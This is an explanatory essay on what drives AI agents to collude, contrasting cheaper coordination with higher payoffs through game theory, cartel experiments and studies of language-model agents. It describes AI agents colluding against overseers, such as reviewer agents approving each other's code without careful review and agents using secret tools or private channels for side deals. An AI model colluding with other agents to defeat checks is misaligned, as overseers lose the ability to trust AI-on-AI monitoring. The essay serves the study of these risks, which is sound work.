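# Cheaper Coordination or Stronger Incentives: What Makes AI Agents Collude

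## What is the difference between cheaper coordination and a higher payoff to cooperating?

AI agents collude when they act together in ways that benefit them at the expense of a third party or of the task people gave them. An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, and its overseer is the person or institution whose instructions and checks it is supposed to comply with. Collusion matters for AI safety because many schemes for controlling AI use one system to check another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that such schemes may fail if the systems learn to collude without anyone knowing.

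Suppose an engineer has two agents write code and review each other's work. A careful review takes effort, and each agent would rather have its own code approved than sent back. In one version, the agents gain a private channel, so one can offer to approve the other's code in return for the same favour. In another, they have no channel, but the company starts giving both a bonus whenever both approve. Either change could lead the agents to approve each other's code without careful review, and the engineer could not tell from the approved code which change was responsible.

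The channel lowers the *coordination cost*, which is what agents must spend or risk to find partners, agree on a plan, check that everyone keeps to it and enforce it, with the payoffs of the outcomes held fixed. The bonus raises the *cooperation incentive*, which is how much more an agent gets from joint action than from acting alone, given what the others do. We can tell them apart by listing what each agent receives under every possible combination of actions. If these payoffs stay the same and only what the agents know, say or can commit to has changed, coordination has become cheaper. If the payoffs have changed, the incentive has changed.

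Penalties belong on the payoff side. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines sanctions as penalties that aim to push the expected payoff of collusion below that of compliance. But if one colluding reviewer retaliates for the other's betrayal by rejecting its code, it uses a move that was already available, and the effort of retaliating is part of the coordination cost.

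Some changes make coordination easier and also raise the payoff to cooperating. If the engineer used to read the agents' messages and penalise deals, a hidden channel makes a deal easier to strike and a penalty less likely, which raises the expected payoff. To isolate the effect of easier coordination, an experiment would have to hold the chance of detection fixed.

### Two games

Game theory makes the rule exact. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination from which no player could gain by changing its own action alone. In the simplest games two players each either cooperate or defect, and four letters give one player's payoffs:

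| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R | S |
| Player defects | T | P |

The prisoner's dilemma has the order $T > R > P > S$. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers two jailed robbers the same deal: if one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Talking therefore cannot produce cooperation in a single round, because even a robber who is certain the other will stay silent gains by confessing.

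Repetition can change that because the same players meet again and can respond to a betrayal in later rounds. A player with the "grim" strategy cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Two grim players are in equilibrium if the game has no fixed last round and both value future payoffs enough.

In the stag hunt, cooperating is worthwhile even in a single round if both players do it. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag, which is worth much more, takes both hunters. The payoff order is $R > T \geq P > S$, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the difficulty is trusting the other player to cooperate. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives examples with $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, in which only the temptation payoff $T$ varies. Once $T$ reaches 3, the stag hunt becomes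 a prisoner's dilemma.

With those payoffs, a player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability $p$ expects $3p$ from cooperating and $Tp + (1 - p)$ from defecting. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when $p$ is above $1/(4 - T)$, the *belief threshold*. With $T = 2$, the threshold is one half. A credible message might raise $p$ from 0.4 to 0.9 without changing the threshold, which depends only on the payoffs. Raising $T$ to 2.5 would lift the threshold to two thirds.

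These messages may not be credible, because they are usually cheap talk: sending them does not change the sender's payoff, and they bind nobody. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested a conjecture by the game theorist Robert Aumann that in one variant of the stag hunt, an agreement to cooperate conveys no information about what the players will do. When $T$ is larger than $P$, a player who means to defect still wants the partner to cooperate, and so has a reason to promise cooperation too. With $T = 1$ in the example above, this motive disappears because a defector gets 1 in either case. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found that non-binding talk moved people towards the better equilibrium, but that its effect depended on the payoffs, in line with Aumann's argument.

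The rule sorts changes cleanly, but their effects interact because the value of a channel depends on the payoffs. To measure both effects, a researcher needs a crossed experiment, which tests every combination of ease of coordination and payoff.

### The agents

Most AI experiments on this subject use one of two kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward, so its payoff is a number that directly shapes its behaviour. A language-model agent runs on a model trained on large amounts of text. It acts by writing messages and using software tools, and written instructions often describe its payoffs.

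According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models are surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. They coordinate poorly, however, in games where both players want to match but prefer different options. Prompting a model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own significantly improved coordination. The prompt doesn't change the payoffs, so the improvement counts as cheaper coordination.

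Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, give a starker case. They had four different language models play a stag hunt, with and without the chance to send a single word beforehand. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%, with the payoffs unchanged. They also ran a small crossed experiment on a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that the game multiplies and shares out, and can pay to punish each other:

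| Multiplier | Contributions without talk | Contributions with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% |
| 4.0 | 55% | 100% |

Without talk, the higher multiplier added only 7 points. Talk added 23 points at the low multiplier and 45 at the high one. At the low multiplier, however, talk cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled goodwill. Changing the multiplier also doesn't isolate the effect of a higher payoff to cooperating. In the standard version of the game, four players share the pot equally, so at a multiplier of 4 each player gets back every token they contribute and loses nothing by contributing, whatever the others do.

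A private channel, like the one the two code reviewers gained, does not always make coordination easier either. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of language-model agents cooperated 59% of the time without communication and 92% with public or full communication. With private messages only, the average was 70%, and cooperation in groups of Gemini agents fell from 55.5% to 31.5%. Private messages allowed side deals and promises that no one could enforce.

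### What counts as collusion

Nobody would object to most of the cooperation in these games. Hammond and colleagues use the word collusion only for cooperation that people do not want, and distinguish it from two other ways groups of AI agents fail, miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to align their actions. In one of their experiments, a model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian ones failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to prevent much miscoordination, but collusion may get worse as AI becomes more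 capable.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott et al., 2023) gives the standard formal definition of collusion. A policy is an agent's rule for acting on what it observes, and a joint policy contains one such rule for every agent. Given two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, a group of at least two colluders and a separate group of at least one victim, $\pi'$ is *weakly collusive* relative to $\pi$ if every colluder's expected payoff is higher under $\pi'$ and every victim's is lower. It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both joint policies are Nash equilibria. For example, two stag hunters who switch from hares to a stag at a bystander's expense can collude strongly, but two players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma can collude only weakly because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there. The definition compares joint policies within the same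 game, with the same payoffs, so it identifies a collusive outcome but not what led the agents to it.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that language models may have no coherent payoffs to compare, and that agents can swap the roles of colluder and victim during a game. Their definition of collusion also requires communication, and they call behavior without it coordination or cooperation. Because they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, the definition allows for tacit collusion, in which agents observe and respond to each other's actions without any message or agreement. It excludes agents that behave alike without any contact.

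Under *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, a coalition colludes when it steers the system away from the objective its designers intended, even if no agent in the group is harmed. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which four agents tend a river and can freeze one another. When two of them received secret tools, the average score of the other two fell from 5.54 to 0.32. The colluders' own score went from 6.79 to 5.87, which was not a significant change. Under a strict reading, the formal definition does not cover this case, because the colluders gained nothing measurable.

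People also disagree about whether collusion has to be secret. Commenters on a 2026 forum post, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, proposed that collusion simply means a secret agreement. The post's author replied that people readily used the word for a group of OpenAI agents that seldom tried to hide from humans. The post also describes a monitoring system and a human auditor who together shut down a hacking agent. They gain at the agent's expense, so under the formal definition they have colluded against it. Payoffs alone don't distinguish this from a conspiracy. The definition has to include the overseer because somebody must specify whose interests, or which task, the agents were meant to serve.

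### When agents only seem to cooperate

Even a clearly harmful joint outcome may involve neither mechanism. If the company rewards each reviewer for every approval it gives, both will approve everything, and neither needs the other. This is an *individual incentive*, a reward an agent gets for its own act regardless of what its partner does.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, isolated an agent's response to its own payoff by scripting the partner's behaviour. The agent could answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give up $k$ to uncover a hazard that threatened its partner. Uncovering the hazard made the team succeed, and the agent received a share $\alpha$ of the team's reward. Helping was therefore better for the agent only if $\alpha$ exceeded $0.35 + k$. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly at that threshold. It never helped when helping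 was slightly less rewarding than answering its own question, and always helped when it was slightly more rewarding. Two such agents could appear loyal to each other while each responded only to its own reward.

Another model in the same experiment, Anthropic's Fable 5, understood the payoffs perfectly but still helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff. So language models don't always act on the payoffs an experimenter sets. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and helping at a loss belongs in the second category. Sorting experiments by rule still works because it concerns what the experimenter changed, but inferring an agent's motive from the result takes more evidence.

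The other rival explanation is a *learning artefact*, an outcome that looks collusive but comes from how an algorithm explores or updates rather than from a strategy of rewards and punishments. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took reinforcement-learning agents that had learned to charge collusive prices and moved them to new test environments. Collusion consistently broke down, and the agents went back to the prices of a one-round equilibrium, because they had overfitted to the rivals they trained with. This result is consistent with a learning artefact, but a real scheme of rewards and punishments could also break down if it were too closely tailored to one rival. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which agents collude only if they keep their payoffs above the equilibrium level, at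 a third party's expense, by punishing whoever deviates. A researcher can test for such punishment by forcing one agent to deviate and watching how the others respond.

Which remedy might work depends on which explanation is right. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion, which made collusion less profitable. In a container shipping case, Idowu and colleagues recount, it imposed no fine but made the companies stop publishing non-binding announcements of future prices, which left each less sure of what the others would do. For the two code reviewers, closing the private channel would leave the bonus for joint approval in place and would do nothing about a payment for each separate approval. If the bonus were cancelled, they could still trade favours as long as skipping a careful review saved them effort.

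## How does a model of repeated play keep the two apart?

Economists model cartels as a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat with no fixed last round, and two agents that review each other's code every week fit the same model. The *patience threshold* is how patient an agent must be to keep to a collusive deal when it is certain that its partner will. If it isn't certain, the belief threshold is how confident it must be, which now depends on future rounds as well.

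### Patience

The agents in the model are two sellers. In a round when both keep their prices high, each earns the collusive payoff $R$. When both compete, each earns the competitive payoff $P$. A seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns the deviation payoff $T$, and the rival gets $S$. Future payoffs count for less than present ones, so an agent multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the payoff of the round after that by $\delta^2$, and so on. The discount factor can represent impatience or the probability that another round takes place. Experiments with people usually treat it as a probability, and a computer decides at random after each round whether the game continues.

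Suppose the partner plays grim, so that a single betrayal ends its cooperation for good. An agent that keeps to the deal earns $R$ in every round, which adds up to $R/(1-\delta)$. An agent that betrays its partner earns $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Keeping to the deal is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \geq T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad \delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

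The last fraction is the patience threshold. It equals the deviation payoff minus the collusive payoff, divided by the deviation payoff minus the competitive payoff. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* that grim can support collusion at lower discount factors than any other strategy because it uses the harshest possible punishment. So if the discount factor is below the threshold, no equilibrium has both agents cooperating in every round.

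With $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, the patience threshold is $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$. If a bonus raises $R$ to 4, the threshold drops to 0.25. A promise from the partner doesn't change the threshold, which is calculated on the assumption that the agent is already certain of its partner. A higher discount factor makes the arrangement worth more, so it counts as an incentive, and an experiment on coordination has to hold it fixed.

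### Confidence

Above the patience threshold collusion is an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection, and an agent has to choose without knowing which of the two its partner has in mind. Suppose the partner plays grim with probability $p$ and otherwise always defects, and the agent picks one of the same two strategies. Its total payoffs are:

| | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
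| Agent plays grim | $R/(1-\delta)$ | $S + \delta P/(1-\delta)$ |
| Agent always defects | $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$ | $P/(1-\delta)$ |

This is a stag hunt. If the partner plays grim, the agent gains by playing grim too, and the gain is

$$G = \frac{\delta (R-P)}{1-\delta} - (T-R),$$

the value of all later cooperation minus the one-off profit from betrayal. If the partner always defects, playing grim costs the agent $L = P - S$. It pays this only once, because it defects from the second round on. Grim is therefore the better choice when $pG$ is larger than $(1-p)L$, or

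$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

This is the belief threshold for the repeated game. If $\delta$ is below the patience threshold, $G$ is negative and no value of $p$ is high enough.

Take a discount factor of 0.55, slightly above the patience threshold of 0.5. With $R = 3$, later cooperation is worth 2.44 and the profit from betrayal is 2, so $G$ is only 0.44. Since $L$ is 1, the agent needs to be about 69% confident in its partner. With $R = 4$, later cooperation is worth more and betrayal gains less. $G$ rises to 2.67 and the agent needs only about 27%. The same calculation at a discount factor of 0.4 completes the table:

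| Confidence needed | Collusive payoff 3 | Collusive payoff 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.55 | 69% | 27% |
| Discount factor 0.4 | no confidence is enough | 50% |

Cheaper coordination raises an agent's confidence in its partner, while a higher payoff lowers the confidence it needs to collude. For example, two agents that are 40% confident in each other and have a discount factor of 0.55 would compete at a payoff of 3. They would collude if a private channel raised their confidence to 80%, or if a bonus raised the payoff to 4 without any communication between them. At a discount factor of 0.4, they would collude only if both changes were made. The channel alone would not be enough because, at a payoff of 3, even a fully trusted partner is worth betraying. The bonus alone would leave them 10 points short of the 50% confidence they need.

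### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have often assumed that players will cooperate whenever cooperation is an equilibrium, so only the patience threshold matters. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a stricter criterion from a set of axioms. It requires a higher discount factor, and it predicted behaviour well in their experiment. Unlike the patience threshold, it depends on $S$, the payoff of a player who cooperates while the partner defects. When they changed $S$ in the experiment, cooperation changed too.

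Researchers usually test this kind of criterion as *risk dominance*. Cooperation is risk dominant if a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim or to defect does better by playing grim, which means the belief threshold is below 50%. In the example above, with a payoff of 3, cooperation is an equilibrium once the discount factor reaches 0.5 but is risk dominant only once it reaches 0.6.

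Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new partner drawn at random for every game. They fixed $T$ at 50, $P$ at 25 and $S$ at 12, and varied the cooperative payoff and the chance of another round. The last column gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games:

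| Chance of another round | $R$ | Patience threshold | Belief threshold | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | none | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation rises as the belief threshold falls, apart from one small reversal between the second and third rows. The fourth and fifth rows are the most informative because the two thresholds give opposite predictions for them. With $R = 48$ and even odds of another round, the discount factor exceeds the patience threshold by 0.42. With $R = 40$ and a three-quarters chance of another round, it exceeds the threshold by only 0.35. The patience threshold alone therefore predicts more cooperation in the first game. The belief threshold predicts more in the second, which matches the results, as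 39% of players cooperated in the first game and 61% in the second.

The differences grew with practice. After more than a hundred rounds, the share of players who opened with cooperation was 5.5% where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 71% where it was risk dominant.

A larger data set shows a similar pattern. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants and looked at the first round of everyone's seventh game. Cooperation averaged 14% where it was not an equilibrium and 49% where it was. Rates in the second group varied widely, and where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in games played only once. Risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation either. In two of the games where cooperation was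 risk dominant, the chance of another round was 0.875, far above their patience thresholds of 0.25 and 0.33. In one, a betrayed player lost very little, which puts the belief threshold at about 5%, and 86% of players cooperated. In the other, the loss was more than ten times as large relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, the belief threshold was 35%, and only about a third cooperated.

The survey also suggests that beliefs drive these choices. A player whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, who was usually someone else. The effect of payoffs also depends on experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 in their fifteenth. Researchers who let their agents play only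 one game could easily conclude that incentives hardly matter.

None of this shows whether the belief threshold predicts better than its closest alternative, the distance between the discount factor and the level at which cooperation becomes risk dominant. The two measures were too strongly correlated across the pooled games for Dal Bó and Fréchette to tell. Both predict better than the patience threshold because both contain $S$.

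Boczoń et al. tested the model harder by adding players to a game in which cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates. The belief threshold was 33% with one partner. With three partners and the same four payoffs, an agent needs 69% confidence in each, because all three must cooperate and $0.69^3$ is about 0.33. In the last games of a session, 50% of players in pairs cooperated in the first round, compared with 3.5% of players in groups of four.

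They then lowered the stakes in the groups of four, cutting both the gain from betrayal and the loss to a betrayed player from $9 to $1. This brought the threshold back to 33%. After the first round, the cooperation rate in these groups was 41%, close to the 45% in pairs, so the change in payoffs offset the difficulty of relying on more partners by about as much as the model predicts. But in the first round, 79% of players in the lower-stakes game cooperated, far more than in pairs. The belief threshold seems to predict whether groups keep cooperating better than it predicts whether their members start by cooperating.

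### What the model leaves out

The agents in the model already have a partner and a plan. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, distinguish between initiating a collusive arrangement and running it. To initiate one, firms must agree on how to raise prices, share the profits, and detect and deter cheating. The theory of repeated games shows that sufficiently patient firms can run such an arrangement without any central organisation, but Green and his colleagues observe that it does not explain how firms would arrive at one. Much of the coordination cost comes from initiating the arrangement, and the model compresses all of it into the single number $p$.

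Dividing the gains is not a problem in a symmetric game where both agents cooperate in every round, but it can be under other arrangements. With a cooperation payoff of 3 and a discount factor of 0.4, steady cooperation is impossible, but the agents could take turns exploiting each other. The one that gives way first would earn 0, then 5, then 0 again, and so on. This is worth 2.38 in total, compared with 1.67 from permanent defection, so taking turns can also be an equilibrium. It is awkward to reach without talking, since each agent would rather exploit first. The earlier conclusion about talk therefore holds for steady cooperation but not for every possible deal. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe in their survey, only this kind of turn-taking was an equilibrium, and there was some evidence that people found it.

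The derivation also assumes that an agent always notices a betrayal. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, relax this in a model of two sellers. If a betrayal comes to light only with probability $\rho$, the patience threshold becomes

$$\frac{T-R}{(T-R) + \rho(R-P)}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a $\rho$ of one half, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so agents with a discount factor of 0.55 could no longer collude, however much they trusted each other. Checking that a partner keeps to the plan is part of the coordination cost. Lowering that cost can therefore have a second effect, which the simple model leaves out, because a channel that helps agents monitor each other also lowers the patience threshold.

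In the worked example, the collusive payoff rose from 3 to 4 while the deviation payoff stayed at 5. In a real market, a higher collusive price also makes undercutting more profitable. Keppo and his co-authors show that this second effect is larger in their model, so the patience threshold rises with the price the sellers aim for. If $T$ rose to 8 when $R$ rose to 4, the threshold would be 0.57 instead of 0.25. Saying that collusion "pays more" in an experiment is therefore too loose, because the incentive to collude depends on how the collusive payoff compares with the payoff from betraying a partner who colludes.

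Finally, the agents in the model maximise their own payoffs. Some people cooperate even where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, and Fable 5 helped its partner at a loss in Malenfant's experiment. Such agents' true payoffs differ from the ones the experimenter wrote down, so a threshold calculated from the written payoffs will be inaccurate. It is safer to predict the direction of a change than its size.

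### The crossed experiment

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, ran a crossed experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 132 students. The experiment varied whether each pair had a free 60-second chat before every repeated game and whether $S$ was 0 or 70, while $T$, $R$ and $P$ stayed at 100, 90 and 80. The chance of another round was 0.75 and the patience threshold was 0.5 in all four cells. If cooperation depended only on that threshold, it should not have differed between cells. The belief thresholds below follow from the formula above. Confidence is the average probability that players gave to their partner's cooperation in the first game, and cooperation is the share of players who cooperated in the opening round, over all five games.

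| | Belief threshold | Confidence | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat, $S = 0$ | 80% | 35% | 22% |
| No chat, $S = 70$ | 33% | 55% | 51% |
| Chat, $S = 0$ | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| Chat, $S = 70$ | 33% | 82% | 97% |

More than half of the players cooperated in the three cells where average confidence exceeded the threshold, compared with fewer than a quarter in the remaining cell. Chat increased cooperation more than the higher $S$ did. It added 56 percentage points when $S$ was low and 46 when $S$ was high, while the higher $S$ added 29 points without chat and 19 with it.

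The confidence column shows that, without chat, players also trusted each other more when $S$ was 70, presumably because they realised that their partner had less to fear as well. The model doesn't include this effect. A payoff change can therefore both lower the confidence an agent needs and raise the confidence it has, and an experimenter who doesn't measure beliefs will attribute the whole change in behaviour to the incentive. Andres's experiment also doesn't show what happens when successful collusion becomes more rewarding, because $S$ affects only what an agent earns when its attempt to collude fails, and two agents that succeed earn 90 each in every cell.

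Two other experiments varied the conditions under which people could talk. Boczoń and her colleagues found a setting in which fewer than 1% of players opened with cooperation, and a chat beforehand raised this to 95%. When they lowered the discount factor until cooperation was barely an equilibrium, the effect of chat disappeared. The model predicts this because an agent right at the patience threshold would need complete confidence. Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg (2017), in *'I'm just a soul whose intentions are good'*, studied repeated games with noise. Communication raised cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when they were low. The model can't explain why communication reduced cooperation, although it can explain cases where communication has no effect.

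Whether the channel, the bonus or both are necessary depends on where the agents start. Return to the example with payoffs of 3 and 4, and let a channel raise confidence to 80%. The same two changes can then produce four different patterns:

| | Channel needed | Bonus needed | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Discount factor* | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| *Confidence without the channel* | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
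| No channel, payoff 3 | compete | compete | compete | compete |
| Channel, payoff 3 | collude | compete | collude | compete |
| No channel, payoff 4 | compete | collude | collude | compete |
| Channel, payoff 4 | collude | collude | collude | collude |

If easier coordination makes agents collude, they will collude when they have a channel, at either payoff. If the incentive is responsible, they will collude when there is a bonus, with or without a channel. Comparing only the first cell with the last would give the same result in all four columns, so an experiment needs the two middle cells to tell the mechanisms apart.

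Even a full set of four cells can mislead if the bonus is an individual incentive. The results would look like those in the "bonus needed" column even though neither agent was relying on the other. The experimenter can catch this by replacing one agent with a script that always defects. An agent that had been cooperating for the sake of the joint payoff will soon stop, while an agent with an individual incentive will keep cooperating.

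## What does talking do for a cartel when the payoffs stay the same?

In Andres's experiment, a minute of chat raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points without changing anyone's payoffs. That result doesn't show what the players needed to say to each other. A cartel, a group of sellers that agree to keep prices high, must settle on a price, and each seller must expect to lose by undercutting the others. A document from a European price-fixing case of the mid-1980s covers both points. In it, Finnish wood pulp exporters promise to leave Spain to the leading Spanish producer if it raises its prices abroad, and threaten to reconsider if they hear of prices below $360. Cooper and Kühn (2014) quote this document in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* and then test which parts of such a conversation make collusion last.

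### A cartel in two periods

In their game, two sellers each choose a low, medium or high price, see the result, and then choose once more. One seller's payoffs in the first period are:

| Own price | Rival charges Low | Rival charges Medium | Rival charges High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 |

In the second period they are:

| Own price | Rival charges Low | Rival charges Medium | Rival charges High |
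|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | 4 | 4 | 120 |

If the first period were the whole game, both sellers would end up at Low. A seller facing High earns 114 by charging Medium and only 60 by charging High, and a seller facing Medium does better with Low. The second period stands in for the entire future of a longer game, and there any matching pair of prices is an equilibrium. The sellers can therefore make their second-period price depend on what happened in the first. For a seller whose rival charges High in the first period, the totals are:

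| First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Charge High | Both charge High | 180 |
| Undercut with Medium | Both charge High | 234 |
| Undercut with Medium | Both charge Medium | 204 |
| Undercut with Medium | Both charge Low | 144 |

Only the harshest punishment makes undercutting worse than keeping the deal. The threat to charge Low is credible in one sense, because a seller that expects its rival to charge Low earns 30 by doing the same and 4 otherwise. But carrying out the threat also hurts the seller that kept the deal, since it gives up a possible 120.

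Cooper and Kühn had 346 students play this game for 20 rounds, with a new random partner each round. Nobody could communicate in the first ten. By the tenth, 86% chose Low in the first period and 4% chose High. The students then continued under one of five conditions, all with the same payoff tables:

| What players could send from round 11 | Choice of High in the first period |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Stayed rare |
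| A proposed price for the first period | Rose at first, then almost disappeared |
| The same, plus proposed second-period prices that depended on the first period | Rose at first, then fell to 12% |
| Anything, in a chat before the first period | Started high, fell until round 17, then recovered to 72% |
| Anything, in chats before both periods | Stayed high throughout |

The third condition is the most surprising, because players could propose High and threaten Low, which is all the theory says they need. A player made an explicit threat in 24% of pairs, compared with 18% in the single-chat condition. But 90% of the threats were to charge Medium, which leaves the cheater with 204, more than the 180 it would get by complying. Players who received such a threat cheated on 65% of their agreements to charge High, compared with 56% for the others. In the free chat, every explicit threat was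 to charge Low. Cooper and Kühn later let players exchange the limited messages over several turns, which produced more agreements but no more collusion. The number of messages a channel can carry is evidently a poor measure of how much easier it makes coordination.

Players in the limited-message conditions did punish betrayal. After a one-sided betrayal, only 9% of the betrayed players still charged High in the second period when messages covered the first period alone, compared with 45% after a free chat. Cheating was still profitable, mostly because the partner was likely to cheat too. The players lacked confidence in each other, and punishment that nobody had announced in advance did little to change that.

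### Threats, promises and scolding

In the single-chat condition, receiving an explicit threat lowered a player's probability of cheating on an agreement by 26 percentage points. Receiving a promise had no significant effect. Players who sent a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, and players who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely. The figures for senders are only associations, since a player may decide on the message and the price together.

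These messages were associated with a difference in what players actually earned by cheating. Players who had sent or received an explicit threat, or had sent a promise, lost an average of 28 points by cheating, and they cheated 14% of the time. Everyone else gained an average of 24 points by cheating and did so 36% of the time. In the model of repeated play, both players know from the start what will happen after a betrayal, but these players had to settle that between themselves.

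Collusion probably jumped as soon as chat became available because chat made it easier to reach an agreement at all. In the chat, 98% of pairs reached one, compared with only about half when messages were limited. Threats don't explain the jump, since players received an explicit threat only four times in the first two rounds with chat. Threats became more common in later rounds, when collusion recovered.

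Under renegotiation theory, a second chat should have destroyed collusion. After a betrayal, both players would earn 120 by charging High and only 30 by carrying out the punishment. If they can talk, they should agree to skip the punishment, and a player who foresees this has no reason to fear it. Players often did skip it. After one-sided cheating, someone proposed High in 89% of the second chats, and 64% of those pairs then both charged it. Players rarely cheated, even though cheating was profitable on average.

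Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the second chat let betrayed players scold, and 73% of them did, often with insults. Of the 76 players, 56 never received a scolding, and they cheated on 2% of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49%, and slightly more often after a scolding than before. Fear of a scolding may have kept most players honest, but the evidence is indirect because those players never received one. The explanation does fit a follow-up experiment in which players could send only limited messages between periods. They couldn't scold, and the extra messages made little difference.

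If this explanation is right, the second chat made coordination easier and also gave agents a new reason not to cheat. The payoff tables stayed the same, but cheating now brought insults, which the tables don't record. An agent that didn't mind insults would face only the weakened financial punishment. Cooper and Kühn doubt that company managers would react as strongly as their students did.

### Vague talk and open refusal

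Real cartels have a reason to be vague, because courts look for explicit agreements. *Communicating Cartel Intentions* (Andres and Bruttel, 2024) studies how much this vagueness hurts them. In the experiment, run in Potsdam, pairs of sellers set prices between 0 and 10 for ten rounds, could chat for up to five minutes, and then set prices for ten more rounds. The cheaper seller took the whole market, so competition would push the price down to 1 or 0, but the pair together earned the most when both charged 10. A third participant played the competition authority.

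Before the chat, each seller stated whether it wanted to talk. In some markets the chat opened only if both did, and in others it opened regardless. Only some sellers saw each other's answers. An algorithm then sorted the conversations into explicit ones, which contained numbers and words such as "agreement" and "profit", and indirect ones, which had more smileys and vague words such as "high". In a regression that also accounted for the sellers' willingness to talk, explicit conversation was associated with prices about 1.7 higher, while chatting itself had no significant effect. However, sellers chose their own words, so some of the explicit talkers may have been keener to collude.

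What the display of answers did is easier to interpret. Take the markets in which the chat opened regardless and at least one seller had not wanted it. When the answers stayed hidden, the average price was 7.28. When both sellers saw them, it was 5.24, slightly below the 5.54 in comparable markets where a refusal had kept the chat closed. The rules on fines were identical in the two chat conditions, so the difference must come from what the sellers knew about each other. (Comparing the two rules for opening the chat is less clean, because under one of them the chat itself exposed sellers to a fine, and under the other the fine depended on what they said and did.)

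Andres and Bruttel calculate that with ten rounds left, a seller should cooperate only if it is at least 63% confident that the other seller will reciprocate. Seeing a refusal presumably left many sellers less confident than that, and talking did not restore their confidence. In the five markets where sellers explicitly discussed prices after seeing a refusal, the average price was 4.97.

### When sellers can manage without talking

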